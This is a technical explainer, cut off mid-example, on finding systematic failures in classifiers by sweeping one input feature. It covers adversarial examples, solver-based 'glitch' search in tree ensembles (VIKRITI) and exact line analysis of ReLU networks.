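# Finding systematic failures in image classifiers by varying single input features

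## What it means to vary one feature of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "car", "truck" or "bus". Developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of correct answers on test pictures not used in training. Accuracy is an average, so developers cannot tell from it which properties of a picture go with the errors. One way to find out is to change one quantity in a single picture in small steps, keep everything else the same and record the output at each step. The tester might brighten one pixel, rotate the picture degree by degree, or move the sun across a simulated sky. Sometimes the output changes for no visible reason, as when the classifier answers "car" at 10 degrees, "truck" at 12 and "car" again at 14. Researchers disagree about how much such a case reveals about the classifier.

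A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write a classifier as a function f that maps m pixel values to one of k classes. Most classifiers compute a number for each class, the *score*, and then report the class with the highest score, the *label*. In a neural network, the scores usually come from softmax, a formula that makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. The highest score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, but with two classes a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it.

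The *feature* is the single quantity that the tester varies, and a *sweep* is a series of inputs in which the feature takes successive values while all other quantities stay fixed. Plotting the score of one class against the feature gives a curve. Statisticians use the same curve under other names. For example, *midr* (2025), a paper on interpreting opaque models, defines a "Ceteris Paribus curve" as the output of the model f when feature j takes a new value and every other feature keeps the value it has in the observation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the classifier is a function of 150,528 variables and the curve is a one-dimensional slice through it.

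A slice describes one picture, and averaging slices over many pictures can hide what each one shows. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated data in which the outcome rose with a feature for about half of the cases and fell with it for the rest. Their fitted model's average curve was almost flat, although the individual curves clearly rose or fell. Averaging would also hide a dip that occurs at a different angle for each car.

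### Four kinds of feature

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a parked car, seen from the front left on a grey day, as "car" with a score of 0.95. The simplest feature to vary is the value of one pixel, say on the door, which in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255. This gives 256 possible pictures. A tester can try them all, and a person would hardly see a difference between them.

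A transformation parameter, such as a rotation angle, a shift or a change of scale, also applies to the finished photograph. Changing that one number changes nearly every pixel value, because software has to recompute the picture on a new grid and fill any corners left empty. The view of the car is still the one the camera captured, so rotating the image cannot show the car's far side.

The feature can be a scene parameter, such as the direction a car points, the height of the camera or the position of the sun. To vary such a parameter, the tester builds a three-dimensional model of the car and the street and passes it to a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera would take.

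Other properties, such as rust or the style of the bodywork, are hard to express as a number in a scene file. The tester can vary them with a generative model, a neural network that produces pictures from a list of numbers. To add rust, the tester finds a direction in which changing those numbers increases the rust, then changes them in that direction. A property varied this way is a generated attribute. The network may also change the wheels or the background, so "all else fixed" holds only approximately.

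Each of these methods can be described by a function g, where g(t) is the image produced when the feature has the value t. The curve plots the classifier's score for g(t) against t. When the feature is a single pixel, g only overwrites one number. A renderer or generative model is a large program with faults of its own, so an unexpected score may come from a flaw in the image rather than in the classifier.

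### The shapes a curve can take

The classifier's car score should stay the same when the tester changes one pixel on the car's door. But an unchanging score can also indicate a failure. If the tester shrinks the car to a dot and the score stays at 0.95, the classifier is probably responding to the street.

The label may also change once along a curve. Suppose a generative model gradually stretches the car into a van. The score for "car" should fall, the score for "van" should rise, and at some point the label has to change. People might put the boundary elsewhere, but they would agree that there should be one.

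Some curves fall and then recover, or rise and then fall back. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls the first shape a "canyon" and the second a "hill". Whether a canyon is suspicious depends mostly on its width and on what the image shows at the lowest point. If a renderer rolls the car about its long axis, the score will probably fall when only the underside is visible and recover as the roll continues. A person who saw only an exhaust pipe and a floor pan might also hesitate. A canyon two degrees wide is suspicious if the car is in plain view throughout, because the viewing angle doesn't explain the drop.

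Repeated oscillation, where the label switches back and forth between "car" and "truck" over a few degrees, is even harder to explain by anything in the scene. Whether a tester sees it depends on the step size. A sweep in five-degree steps can miss a dip two degrees wide, and a few widely spaced samples can make an oscillation look like a single dip. The tester can be sure of missing nothing only when varying a pixel, because all 256 of its possible values can be tested.

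The last shape is a long stretch at one wrong class, as when the classifier labels the car "bus" at every angle from 60 to 120 degrees. The curve changes abruptly only at the two ends of the stretch, so a search for sudden changes may give it too little weight. This could easily be the most harmful shape, since many real photographs will show cars at those angles.

### Robustness and monotonicity

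Researchers already had two formal requirements that seem to rule out the suspicious shapes. A classifier is robust around an input x, for a small distance ε, if every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. A *robustness violation* is a change of label between two inputs within ε of each other.

Every boundary produces violations. As the pictures change gradually from the car to the van, two nearly identical ones must get different labels, unless the classifier gives the whole series one label. Chandra and colleagues make the same point with university admissions. If a department accepts everyone above a cut-off grade, two applicants with almost equal grades can get different decisions even though the rule is working as intended.

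Chandra and colleagues also measured how often this happens, using a public classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and works on numerical records rather than images. An existing tool found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test inputs, and they compared each violation with the nearby training data. In 35 cases, the training data contained close neighbours with different labels, so a boundary was expected there. In 137 cases, all the neighbours had the same label, so the change of label was unexpected. The other 86 had too few neighbours to decide. Across the ten models they examined, the share of violations that were expected ranged from none of 461 to all of 784, so a count of violations is hard to interpret without checking where they lie. One weakness of this method is that it assumes the training labels are correct.

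The other requirement is monotonicity. An output is *monotone* in a feature if it never falls, or never rises, as the feature increases. This makes sense for admissions, where a higher grade should never turn an acceptance into a rejection if all else is equal, but not for pixels. A bright pixel on the door fits a white car and a dark one fits a black car, and whether either is evidence for "car" over "truck" depends on the pixels around it. Chandra and colleagues cite image classification as an example of a task where tree models can be non-monotone.

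For some scene parameters, we can say which way the classifier's score should not move. Thicker fog should not make a car easier to recognise, so a score that rises with the fog is worth investigating. With exposure, however, we would expect the score to rise as a dark image brightens and then fall as it washes out, so a rise followed by a fall is normal.

A failure of both requirements within the same small range is still suspicious. If the department rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65, no cut-off can explain its decisions. Chandra and colleagues call such a rapid reversal a *glitch*.

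### From sensitivity analysis to adversarial examples

Changing one thing at a time is much older than image classifiers. Saltelli, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis*, trace the practice back to Leonardo da Vinci's experiments on friction, which led to the finding that friction depends on the load but not on the apparent area of contact. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued for factorial experiments, which vary several factors together. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, judged that Fisher had clearly won the argument over whether to vary only one factor at a time. In computer modelling, the practice nevertheless survived as the most common form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses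 Are False*, explain that it appeals to modellers because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. They object that such tests leave most combinations of inputs untested and miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Methods that vary all inputs at once have existed for decades, yet Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, still found local approaches dominant in practically all disciplines. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), most people outside the speciality take sensitivity analysis to mean only changing one variable at a time.

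In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values staying in their allowed range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser that balances the size of r against the network's loss for label l. This worked for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered pictures, which they named *adversarial examples*, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. For example, a car detector recognised the original pictures of cars but missed the altered copies.

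Unlike a case found by a sweep, an adversarial example typically changes many pixels by tiny amounts, in a combination that an optimiser chose because it causes errors. Random changes are far less harmful. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after they added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read them, but got none right after much smaller adversarial changes. This result overturned the common assumption that a network that classifies a picture correctly will also be correct on anything almost identical to it.

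### What a striking case may show

Suppose that a sweep of the parked car turns up a narrow canyon, a small range of values where the classifier does badly. The canyon may belong to a *systematic failure*, an error that recurs over many valid inputs sharing a describable property, such as cars seen side-on under a low sun. An input is valid if it belongs to the task and people can agree on its correct label. The canyon may instead be an *artefact of the search*, meaning that it results from how the tester searched and does not show how the classifier behaves on the images it will be used on.

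Varying a feature into a range where no real inputs exist can produce an artefact. Goldstein and colleagues note that only one point on each curve comes from an observation, and the rest are hypothetical. They fitted a neural network to taste ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines and varied the pH. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell and then rose again. That looks like a canyon, but the data contained no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where the curve rose. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the rise to extrapolation, probably from the trend among stronger wines. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where training data are lacking, though they have not tested this. Even if they are right, the data may be missing because such inputs do not occur, like a car balanced on its nose, or because nobody collected them, like images of cars at dusk.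 Users will run into the failure only in the second case.

A large search can find failures even when they are very rare. A small colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values, each with 255 alternatives, can have a single value changed in about 38 million ways. If one in ten million of these changes flipped the label, an exhaustive search would still find about four striking pictures, and someone who saw only those four would get a poor idea of how the classifier usually behaves.

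A failure may also not recur on the next car, or in another network trained for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples carry over between networks. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and altered digits to fool a network from one half. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of these digits, compared with 2.4% of digits altered by random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. So some failures carried over to a network trained on different pictures, but few did when the changes were at their original size.

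That is evidence of a shared weakness, but it comes from pictures that an optimiser built to be misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, close to almost every test picture but almost never encountered in a test set. They said they did not know how often such pictures appear.

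## Searching tree models for glitches with a solver

A sweep tests only one picture, and only at the values tried. To search every possible input, Chandra and colleagues wrote the glitch as equations and inequalities and gave them to a solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying all the conditions or proves that none exist. Their tool, VIKRITI, works on decision tree ensembles, and it found glitches in all fifteen models they tried. Two of those models almost certainly classify handwritten digits. Chandra and colleagues compare the behaviour to a glitch in an electronic circuit, which is a brief disturbance of a pulse with no certain cause.

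### The definition of a glitch

Take three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that are identical except in one feature, whose value rises from the first input to the last. Write f(x) for the score. The three inputs form an α-glitch if f(x) is lower than both f(x⁻) and f(x⁺), or higher than both, and if

min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

The left-hand side is the smaller of the two jumps in the score, divided by the distance between the outer points. This is the magnitude of the glitch, because it is the largest α for which the inequality holds.

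Suppose the score is 0.70 when the feature is 0.50, 0.42 when it is 0.51, and 0.66 when it is 0.52. The score falls by 0.28 and then rises by 0.24. The magnitude is the smaller jump divided by the distance between the outer points, or 0.24/0.02 = 12. With two classes, the label also changes and then changes back, because only the middle score is below 0.5.

Using the smaller jump keeps ordinary class boundaries from ranking high. If the scores were 0.90, 0.20 and 0.21, the curve would fall sharply and barely recover, so the magnitude would be only 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The definition also works when f returns a label coded as 0 or 1. Both jumps then equal 1, so the magnitude depends only on the distance.

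Only one feature may vary within a glitch. Chandra and colleagues leave glitches in which several features change together for later work.

### A limit for smooth models

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that moving the input by a distance D never changes the output by more than L times D. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, and a small constant means the output can only change slowly. Chandra and colleagues prove that no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2.

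To prove the bound, let D be the distance between x⁻ and x⁺, and let x lie a fraction λ of the way along. The first jump is at most LλD and the second is at most L(1 − λ)D. Either λ or 1 − λ is at most one half, so the smaller jump is at most LD/2. Dividing by D bounds the magnitude by L/2. The factor of one half appears because the score has to change and then change back within the distance D. In the worked example, a magnitude of 12 means that L must be at least 24. The score also fell by 0.28 over a distance of 0.01, which raises the minimum L to 28.

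A small Lipschitz constant therefore rules out large glitches, but a large one does not imply that there are any. The function eˣ has no glitches because it rises everywhere, yet its slope grows without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The bound does not help with tree ensembles, because their scores change in sudden steps, which have no finite slope. The only way to find out whether a tree ensemble has large glitches is to search for them.

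### Where the steps in a tree ensemble come from

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "pixel 300 is at most 0.4", that each compare one feature with a fixed threshold. The result of each test leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. With two classes, the label depends on whether the total is negative. The sigmoid function converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Most models in the study are gradient-boosted, meaning that training added the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by those before it.

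Each test in a tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with a range of allowed values for each feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bases its method for proving robustness on these boxes. Within any region where boxes from all the trees overlap, one from each tree, the sum of the trees' outputs is constant. As a single feature varies, the sum therefore changes only at thresholds.

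A glitch needs a step down and a step up, so the varied feature must have at least two thresholds, a and b, with x⁻ ≤ a < x ≤ b < x⁺. If no threshold separated x⁻ from x, both inputs would take the same path through every tree and receive the same score.

Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds belong to different trees, but their proof establishes only that there are two thresholds. A single tree can produce a glitch if its output is 1 for feature values up to 0.3, 0 from there to 0.6, and 1 above that. In a large ensemble of shallow trees, though, the thresholds will often come from different trees. For example, one tree may lower the total at 0.3 and another may raise it at 0.6. Neither tree is unusual by itself, so someone inspecting the trees one by one would have no reason to flag either.

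### Why the search is hard

Listing all pairs of thresholds on one feature is easy, but the height of each step depends on the values of all the other features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete. A proposed glitch is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large ensemble. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

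The proof turns a known hard problem into a search for glitches. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes all m of its clauses true, where each clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". For each clause, the proof builds a small subtree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. It puts one copy of the subtree in a tree that is active only when an extra feature r is at most −0.5, and another in a tree that is active only when r is above 0.5 − ε, for a small number ε. Each tree outputs 0 when it is inactive.

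As r increases, the total starts at the number of true clauses, drops to zero for a stretch of width 1 − ε, and then returns to its starting value. The drop has depth m only if all m clauses are true. If ε is smaller than 1/m, a drop of depth m contains a glitch of magnitude above m, but a drop of depth m − 1 does not. A program that could always find the glitch would therefore also solve the formula. These trees are only four tests deep, so the problem remains hard even for shallow trees.

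When each tree in an ensemble makes only a single test, the total is a sum of separate one-feature curves, so dips in the total can be read off each curve. Changes of label are harder to find, because the other features have to bring the total close to zero before a small step can flip its sign. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding two inputs that differ in one feature and receive different labels is NP-hard even for single-test trees.

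All of these results concern the worst case. How long a search takes on a model that someone actually uses is an empirical matter.

### Three linked copies of one input

VIKRITI expresses the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Alex Kantchelian, J. D. Tygar and Anthony Joseph published such an encoding for tree ensembles in 2016, to find the smallest change to a given input that alters its label. The encoding has one unknown for each test in the trees, equal to 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails, and one unknown for each leaf. Further constraints ensure that an input that passes a feature's "at most 0.3" test also passes its "at most 0.5" test, and that exactly one leaf in each tree is active.

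Chandra and colleagues use three copies of all these unknowns, one for each point of the glitch, and link the copies with four conditions:

- every feature except the varied one has the same value in all three copies;
- the varied feature increases from the first copy to the third;
- the total changes sign between the first copy and the second, and changes back by the third;
- the smaller jump is at least α times the distance between the outer points.

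The solver chooses every feature value, including those that stay fixed along the sweep, so the user doesn't supply a starting picture. If the solver proves that the conditions contradict one another, the ensemble has no such glitch anywhere, which sampling could not establish. For a local search, the user restricts all three copies to a small region around a chosen input.

The third condition makes the search narrower than the definition of a glitch. A score that goes from 0.95 to 0.55 and back to 0.95 meets the definition, but the encoding excludes it because the label never changes.

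VIKRITI can search one named feature at a fixed α, search all features at a fixed α, or look for the largest glitch in the model. The formula printed for the last task is the smaller jump minus α times the distance, with α left free. Maximising this would push α towards zero, so the tool presumably works differently, perhaps by raising α in steps.

Chandra and colleagues ran the searches with Gurobi, a commercial program for problems of this type, and compared it with Z3, which solves logical formulas that include arithmetic. On one diabetes model with 20 trees, Gurobi took 0.78 seconds per feature on average and Z3 took 19 minutes. On ten of the fifteen models, Z3 did not settle any feature within the 5,000-second limit. Another advantage of Gurobi is that the user can stop it at any time and keep the best glitch found so far.

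### What the searches found

The fifteen models have between 4 and 1,000 trees each and include predictors of bankruptcy, heart failure and machine breakdown. Chandra and colleagues scaled all numerical features to run from 0 to 1, so that glitch magnitudes are comparable across models. The largest magnitude they found was 2.66, in a model that predicts defects in steel plates. The search for the largest glitch ran out of time for five models, so their figures are only lower bounds.

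They also ran local searches on ten models, all from the collection of Chen and colleagues, drawing 100 test inputs per feature and looking for glitches and robustness violations within a distance ε of each input. For the robustly trained ijcnn1 model, which classifies numerical records with 22 features, they compared the 258 robustness violations with the training data and sorted them into anticipated, unanticipated and inconclusive ones. VIKRITI found 34 glitches around the same 2,200 inputs. The table compares the local results with the global search of each feature at α = 0.001.

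| Data and training | ε | Robustness violations | Local glitches | Features with a glitch | Features proved free | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.278 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.067 | 120 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 392 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.004 | 352 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 0.004 | 258 | 34 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
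| ijcnn1, ordinary | 0.004 | 396 | 31 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Web spam, robust | 0.004 | 461 | 0 | 68 | 7 | 1 |
| Web spam, ordinary | 0.004 | 125 | 72 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits, robust (BMR) | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 254 | 100 | 21 |
| Digits, ordinary (BMU) | 0.004 | 2,352 | 0 | 249 | 106 | 2 |

There were 5,440 robustness violations and 177 local glitches in total. Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches are the better sign of something wrong because many violations are anticipated and glitches are much rarer, but rarity alone doesn't establish that. A fair comparison would need the share of glitches that are unanticipated, which they do not report. Counting unanticipated violations also ranks the models differently from counting glitches. The robust web spam model has 333 unanticipated violations and no glitches, while the robust diabetes model has 2 unanticipated violations and 23 glitches.

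The paper shows two ijcnn1 glitches in detail. Both are canyons in the same feature, where the model's output falls and then rises again. The nearby training data don't explain one of the canyons, but the training labels near the other follow the same pattern. A glitch can therefore accurately reproduce a pattern in the training data, and the model may even be right.

### The breast-cancer glitch

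One model estimates whether a breast lump is malignant, using measurements from images of cells drawn from the lump with a fine needle. One of these measurements, mean concave points, roughly indicates how many dents the cells' outlines have, and more deformed cells usually mean a higher likelihood of cancer. With all other features fixed, the model's score for malignancy was 0.80 when mean concave points was 0.05069, 0.29 at 0.05259 and 0.71 at 0.0539. A slight increase in deformity would therefore change the model's prediction from probably malignant to probably benign, and another slight increase would change it back.

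Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. This is stronger support than a comparison with training labels could provide, because the oncologists know what the feature means. However, Chandra and colleagues do not describe what they showed or asked the oncologists.

The full list of values also gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could have this record. The negative value may not matter for the dip, because the trees only compare it with thresholds. The training program would have learned those thresholds from positive measurements, so the model should treat −0.6 exactly like a very small positive number. But the solver chooses values without checking whether they can occur. The other values in the record may each be plausible and still never occur together.

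This case also indicates how loose the lower bounds can be. The smaller jump is 0.42, and values on a scale from 0 to 1 are at most 1 apart, so the magnitude is at least 0.42. The timed-out search for the largest glitch in the breast-cancer model gave a lower bound of 0.1.

### Two models that classify handwritten digits

The models BMR and BMU are the closest the study comes to image classification. They appear to distinguish 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the appendix does not mention digits. It lists the models as "binary_robust" and "binary_unrobust", each with 1,000 trees, taken from Chen and colleagues. Of the tasks that Chen and colleagues list, only the MNIST one uses 1,000 trees. Each MNIST picture has 784 pixels, which are the features. One BMU glitch is in feature 601, although the model has only 357 features, which makes sense if the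 numbers refer to pixels and the trees test fewer than half of them. Chen and colleagues give a depth of 6 for their robust model and the appendix gives 5 for BMR, but the 6 could be the maximum allowed in training.

R and U stand for robust and unrobust training. In robust training, the program chooses each threshold by how well it works under the most damaging shift in the features, here up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. BMU comes from ordinary training. Both digit models classify more than 99% of test pictures correctly, but they differ greatly in robustness. Chen and colleagues measured the smallest amount by which every pixel must be free to move before the label can change. Over 500 pictures, this averaged 0.313 for the robust model and 0.057 for the ordinary one.

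VIKRITI found glitches at α = 0.001 in 254 pixels of BMR and 249 of BMU, about two thirds of the pixels in each model. (The BMR results add up to 375 features, although the appendix lists 369, and Chandra and colleagues do not explain the difference.) But the local search found no glitches near the test pictures of digits in either model.

Much of the answer is that the global search's requirements are weak. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an α of 0.001 hardly limits the distance. For example, scores of 0.501, 0.499 and 0.501 at pixel values of 0, 0.5 and 1 would qualify, with a magnitude of 0.002, even though the pixel has gone from black to white. The solver can also set the other pixels to any values that bring the total close to zero, so that even a tiny step changes the label. The global search shows that, for each of these pixels, some arrangement of the others makes the label change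 and change back as the pixel brightens. An image classifier has no reason to be monotone in a pixel, so this is neither surprising nor obviously a fault.

The arrangement need not look like a digit. Varshney and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the glitch study, used a solver to search another tree ensemble trained on MNIST for two inputs with different labels. When the search was unrestricted, it returned a "3" and an "8" that they describe as "meaningless blobs", and they concluded that this pair does not reveal a weakness in the model. When they kept the search close to the training data, they got two pictures that both resemble a 3. The model confidently misclassified the second, which differed from the first in 20 features, as an 8.

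The glitches found in the digit models do not seem large either. The largest magnitude found before time ran out was 0.001 for BMR and 0.04 for BMU. A magnitude of 0.04 could mean a jump of 0.04 over the pixel's whole range. Larger glitches may exist, since neither search finished.

The local result is just as easy to overread. The search radius was 0.004, and neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so the search covered changes of roughly one grey level. The average distance to a change of label is about 14 times that in the ordinary model and 78 times that in the robust one, even when all pixels may change together. The search found no single pixel that could flip the label and flip it back within this small region, but that is very little evidence of what happens when a pixel changes by 20 or 100 levels, which is still a small change to a picture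 of a digit.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the local figures. First, Chen and colleagues had only 1,990 test pictures of 2s and 6s, fewer than the 2,352 violations in BMU, so the sample must have included some pictures more than once. Second, Chandra and colleagues class all 784 violations in BMR as anticipated. By their definition, this means that for each violation, a training picture of a 2 and one of a 6 both lay within 0.004 of the same test picture. Two such pictures would look identical, so either Chandra and colleagues used a wider neighbourhood for the training data or something is wrong with the entries.

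The case that matters most to a user, a real digit in which one pixel takes every value from black to white, falls between the two searches. A tester would not need a solver for it, because 1,990 pictures, 784 pixels and 256 levels give about 400 million images, a manageable number for a tree ensemble to classify. Chen and colleagues did something close to this for individual digits when they calculated how far each pixel could change, with the others fixed, before the label might change. For some pixels, no value between 0 and 1 could alter the label, so those pixels cannot produce a label-changing glitch on that picture, whatever a global search finds. They also found that, for some pixels, a much smaller change might be enough to alter the label in the ordinary model than in the robust one.

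In the comparison between BMR and BMU, robust training moved the nearest change of label more than five times further from the test pictures, but the number of pixels with a glitch somewhere stayed about the same. This kind of training may improve a model near its data and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. But if α = 0.001 is so low that almost any non-monotone pixel passes, the count could not have shown an improvement.

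Chandra and colleagues tested each of the ten models for monotonicity at 10,000 random points and counted 116 failures in BMR and 61 in BMU, the lowest rates among the ten. A solver can find a glitch in most of a model's pixels although random inputs rarely reveal even a break in monotonicity.

Finding one example per pixel doesn't show how much of the input space is affected. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to solver-based work on sensitivity, which tests whether changing chosen features can change a model's output. They argue that a single pair of inputs does not necessarily capture how sensitive a model is, so they count regions instead. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the output is constant within each box. Their program, XCount, estimates how many boxes have a partner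 that differs only in the chosen features and has a very different output. To check the measure, they confirmed that the count falls when the ensemble is trained with regularisation, which discourages overly complicated models.

A similar count for glitches would show whether a pixel has one bad box or millions, but it would give a box full of noise the same weight as one full of digits.

### What the magnitude rewards

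The formula for the magnitude divides by distance, so it favours narrow bands. A jump of 0.05 over a distance of 0.001 has a magnitude of 50, while a jump of 0.5 over a distance of 0.1 has a magnitude of 5. A search for the largest magnitude would return the first. But the second changes the score ten times as much and covers a hundred times as much of the range, so a user is far more likely to encounter it and be harmed by it.

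In a tree ensemble, a band can be as narrow as the gap between two thresholds, which has no lower limit. For pixels, this allows glitches that no saved image can trigger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 256 levels of an image file are multiples of 1/255, so levels 127 and 128 correspond to about 0.4980 and 0.5020. If one tree has a threshold at 0.499 and another has one at 0.501, the band between them contains no level that a file can store. A dip of 0.3 in that band would still have a magnitude of nearly 150.

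Chandra and colleagues do not report how many of the digit glitches depend on such values. A mixed-integer program can easily exclude them by requiring each pixel to be a whole number of levels. The shortest possible glitch would then span two levels, a distance of about 0.0078. For measured features, such as the concavity of a cell, the instrument's precision would set a similar limit.

Restricting the values would not change the preference for narrow bands among those that remain. A tester could report the height of the smaller jump and the width of the band separately, or search for the deepest canyon above some minimum width. The magnitude also depends on the units, so a glitch of magnitude 12 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a magnitude of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 255. Chandra and colleagues scale all features to the same range to address this, but a change of a hundredth of the range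 may be trivial in one feature and serious in another.

### Whether gaps in the training data cause glitches

Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where training data are lacking. They have not tested this, but it is plausible for trees. Where there are few examples, the position of a threshold has little effect on the training error, so thresholds from different trees can fall in almost any order, and the sum of their steps can be erratic.

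The contrast in the digit models fits this account, since the solver finds glitches when it searches the whole input space but not when it searches only near the test pictures. The contrast could also arise simply because the second search covered a much smaller region, only one grey level wide. The ijcnn1 canyon that follows the training labels shows that at least some glitches have another origin. One test would compare the density of training data around glitches with the density around similar inputs that have none. A stronger test would add examples in a gap, retrain the model and see whether the glitch disappears.

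The closest later work comes from overlapping teams and deals with sensitivity. Co-author Namrita Varshney's page on ML Anthology (*Varshney, Namrita*) lists only the 2026 sensitivity paper, which is weak evidence that the glitch study had not appeared at a machine-learning conference. Varshney and colleagues built the kind of search needed to test the conjecture, but they did not test it. One version favours inputs whose individual feature values are common in the data. This is a limited check for images, because a picture can consist entirely of common pixel values and still not be a digit. Another version excludes regions with few data points.

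If the conjecture is right, a glitch search restricted in this way should find far fewer glitches than an unrestricted one. The remaining glitches would be harder to dismiss, because they would involve inputs similar to the training data. Chandra and colleagues also mention promising results on glitches in neural networks but do not report them.

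## Proving what a neural network does along one parameter

Most image classifiers are neural networks. As a feature changes, the total of a tree ensemble stays flat and then jumps at a threshold, while the output of the most common type of neural network follows connected straight segments. A program can find every bend between segments, so it can compute the whole curve for one pixel in one picture, with no gaps between tested values. Rotation is harder because it does not move the pixel values along a straight line, but proofs are still possible.

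### Straight pieces and breakpoints

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. Convolutional layers are affine layers that apply the same few weights at every position in the image. A ReLU layer then replaces every negative number with zero, so relu(x) = max(x, 0).

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that follows a straight line from one input to another through a network of affine and ReLU layers. For a pixel sweep, the two inputs are the same picture with the pixel at its lowest and highest value. An affine layer turns one straight line into another. A ReLU layer bends the line wherever one of the numbers entering it crosses zero. If that number is q at the start of the line and r at the end, it crosses zero at a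 fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at each crossing and sends the pieces through the next layer separately. After the last layer, it has a complete list of breakpoints, and the output changes linearly between neighbouring breakpoints.

Their small example is a network that computes a loan score and a premium from a person's age and income. They vary the input from age 20 with an income of $30,000 to age 30 with $50,000. Before the ReLU layer, the first output goes from −1 to 2 and the second from 4 to −2. The first crosses zero a third of the way along and the second two thirds, so the breakpoints are at ages 23.3 and 26.7 and the curve has three pieces.

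The straight pieces describe the raw outputs, one per class, from which softmax computes the scores. The label is the class with the highest raw output, so a program can find each label change by calculating where two lines cross. Two such lines cross at most once, so the label cannot go from "car" to "truck" and back within one piece. The car score can rise and then fall within a piece, but it cannot dip and recover, so every canyon contains a breakpoint. This is because the reciprocal of the score is 1 plus a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex.

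The number of pieces could be very large in a network with l ReLU layers of d units each. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove an upper limit that grows like dˡ, compared with (2ᵈ)ˡ for an earlier method that handles whole regions of inputs instead of lines. In practice, most units stay on one side of zero along the whole line and add no breakpoints. ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur also followed lines from a black picture to test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. In three networks, the lines had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average. A line that changes only one pixel would probably have far fewer.

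Sotoudeh and Thakur also found behaviour that a sweep had missed. They studied neural networks trained to reproduce the advice of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. When they varied the distance to an oncoming plane, the exact curve for one network contained a band of "strong left" inside a long stretch of "weak left". Their sampled plot of the same line did not show the band because its points were too far apart. The band has the shape of a glitch, although the inputs are distances and angles instead of pixels.

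Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. Their curves therefore have fewer places to turn, though one turn is enough to form a canyon.

Testing all 256 values of a pixel in an ordinary image file is simpler than using ExactLine, which is more useful for features that vary continuously, such as a gradual fade from one photograph to another. ExactLine also handles brightness, because adding the same amount to every pixel moves the image along a straight line until some pixels reach black or white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the formula relu(x) − relu(x − 1) keeps them within that range, so a tester can add this limit to the network as an extra layer.

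### A hill made of three ReLUs

A ReLU network can contain a glitch even though its output never jumps. Consider

h(t) = relu(t) − 2 relu(t − 1) + relu(t − 2).

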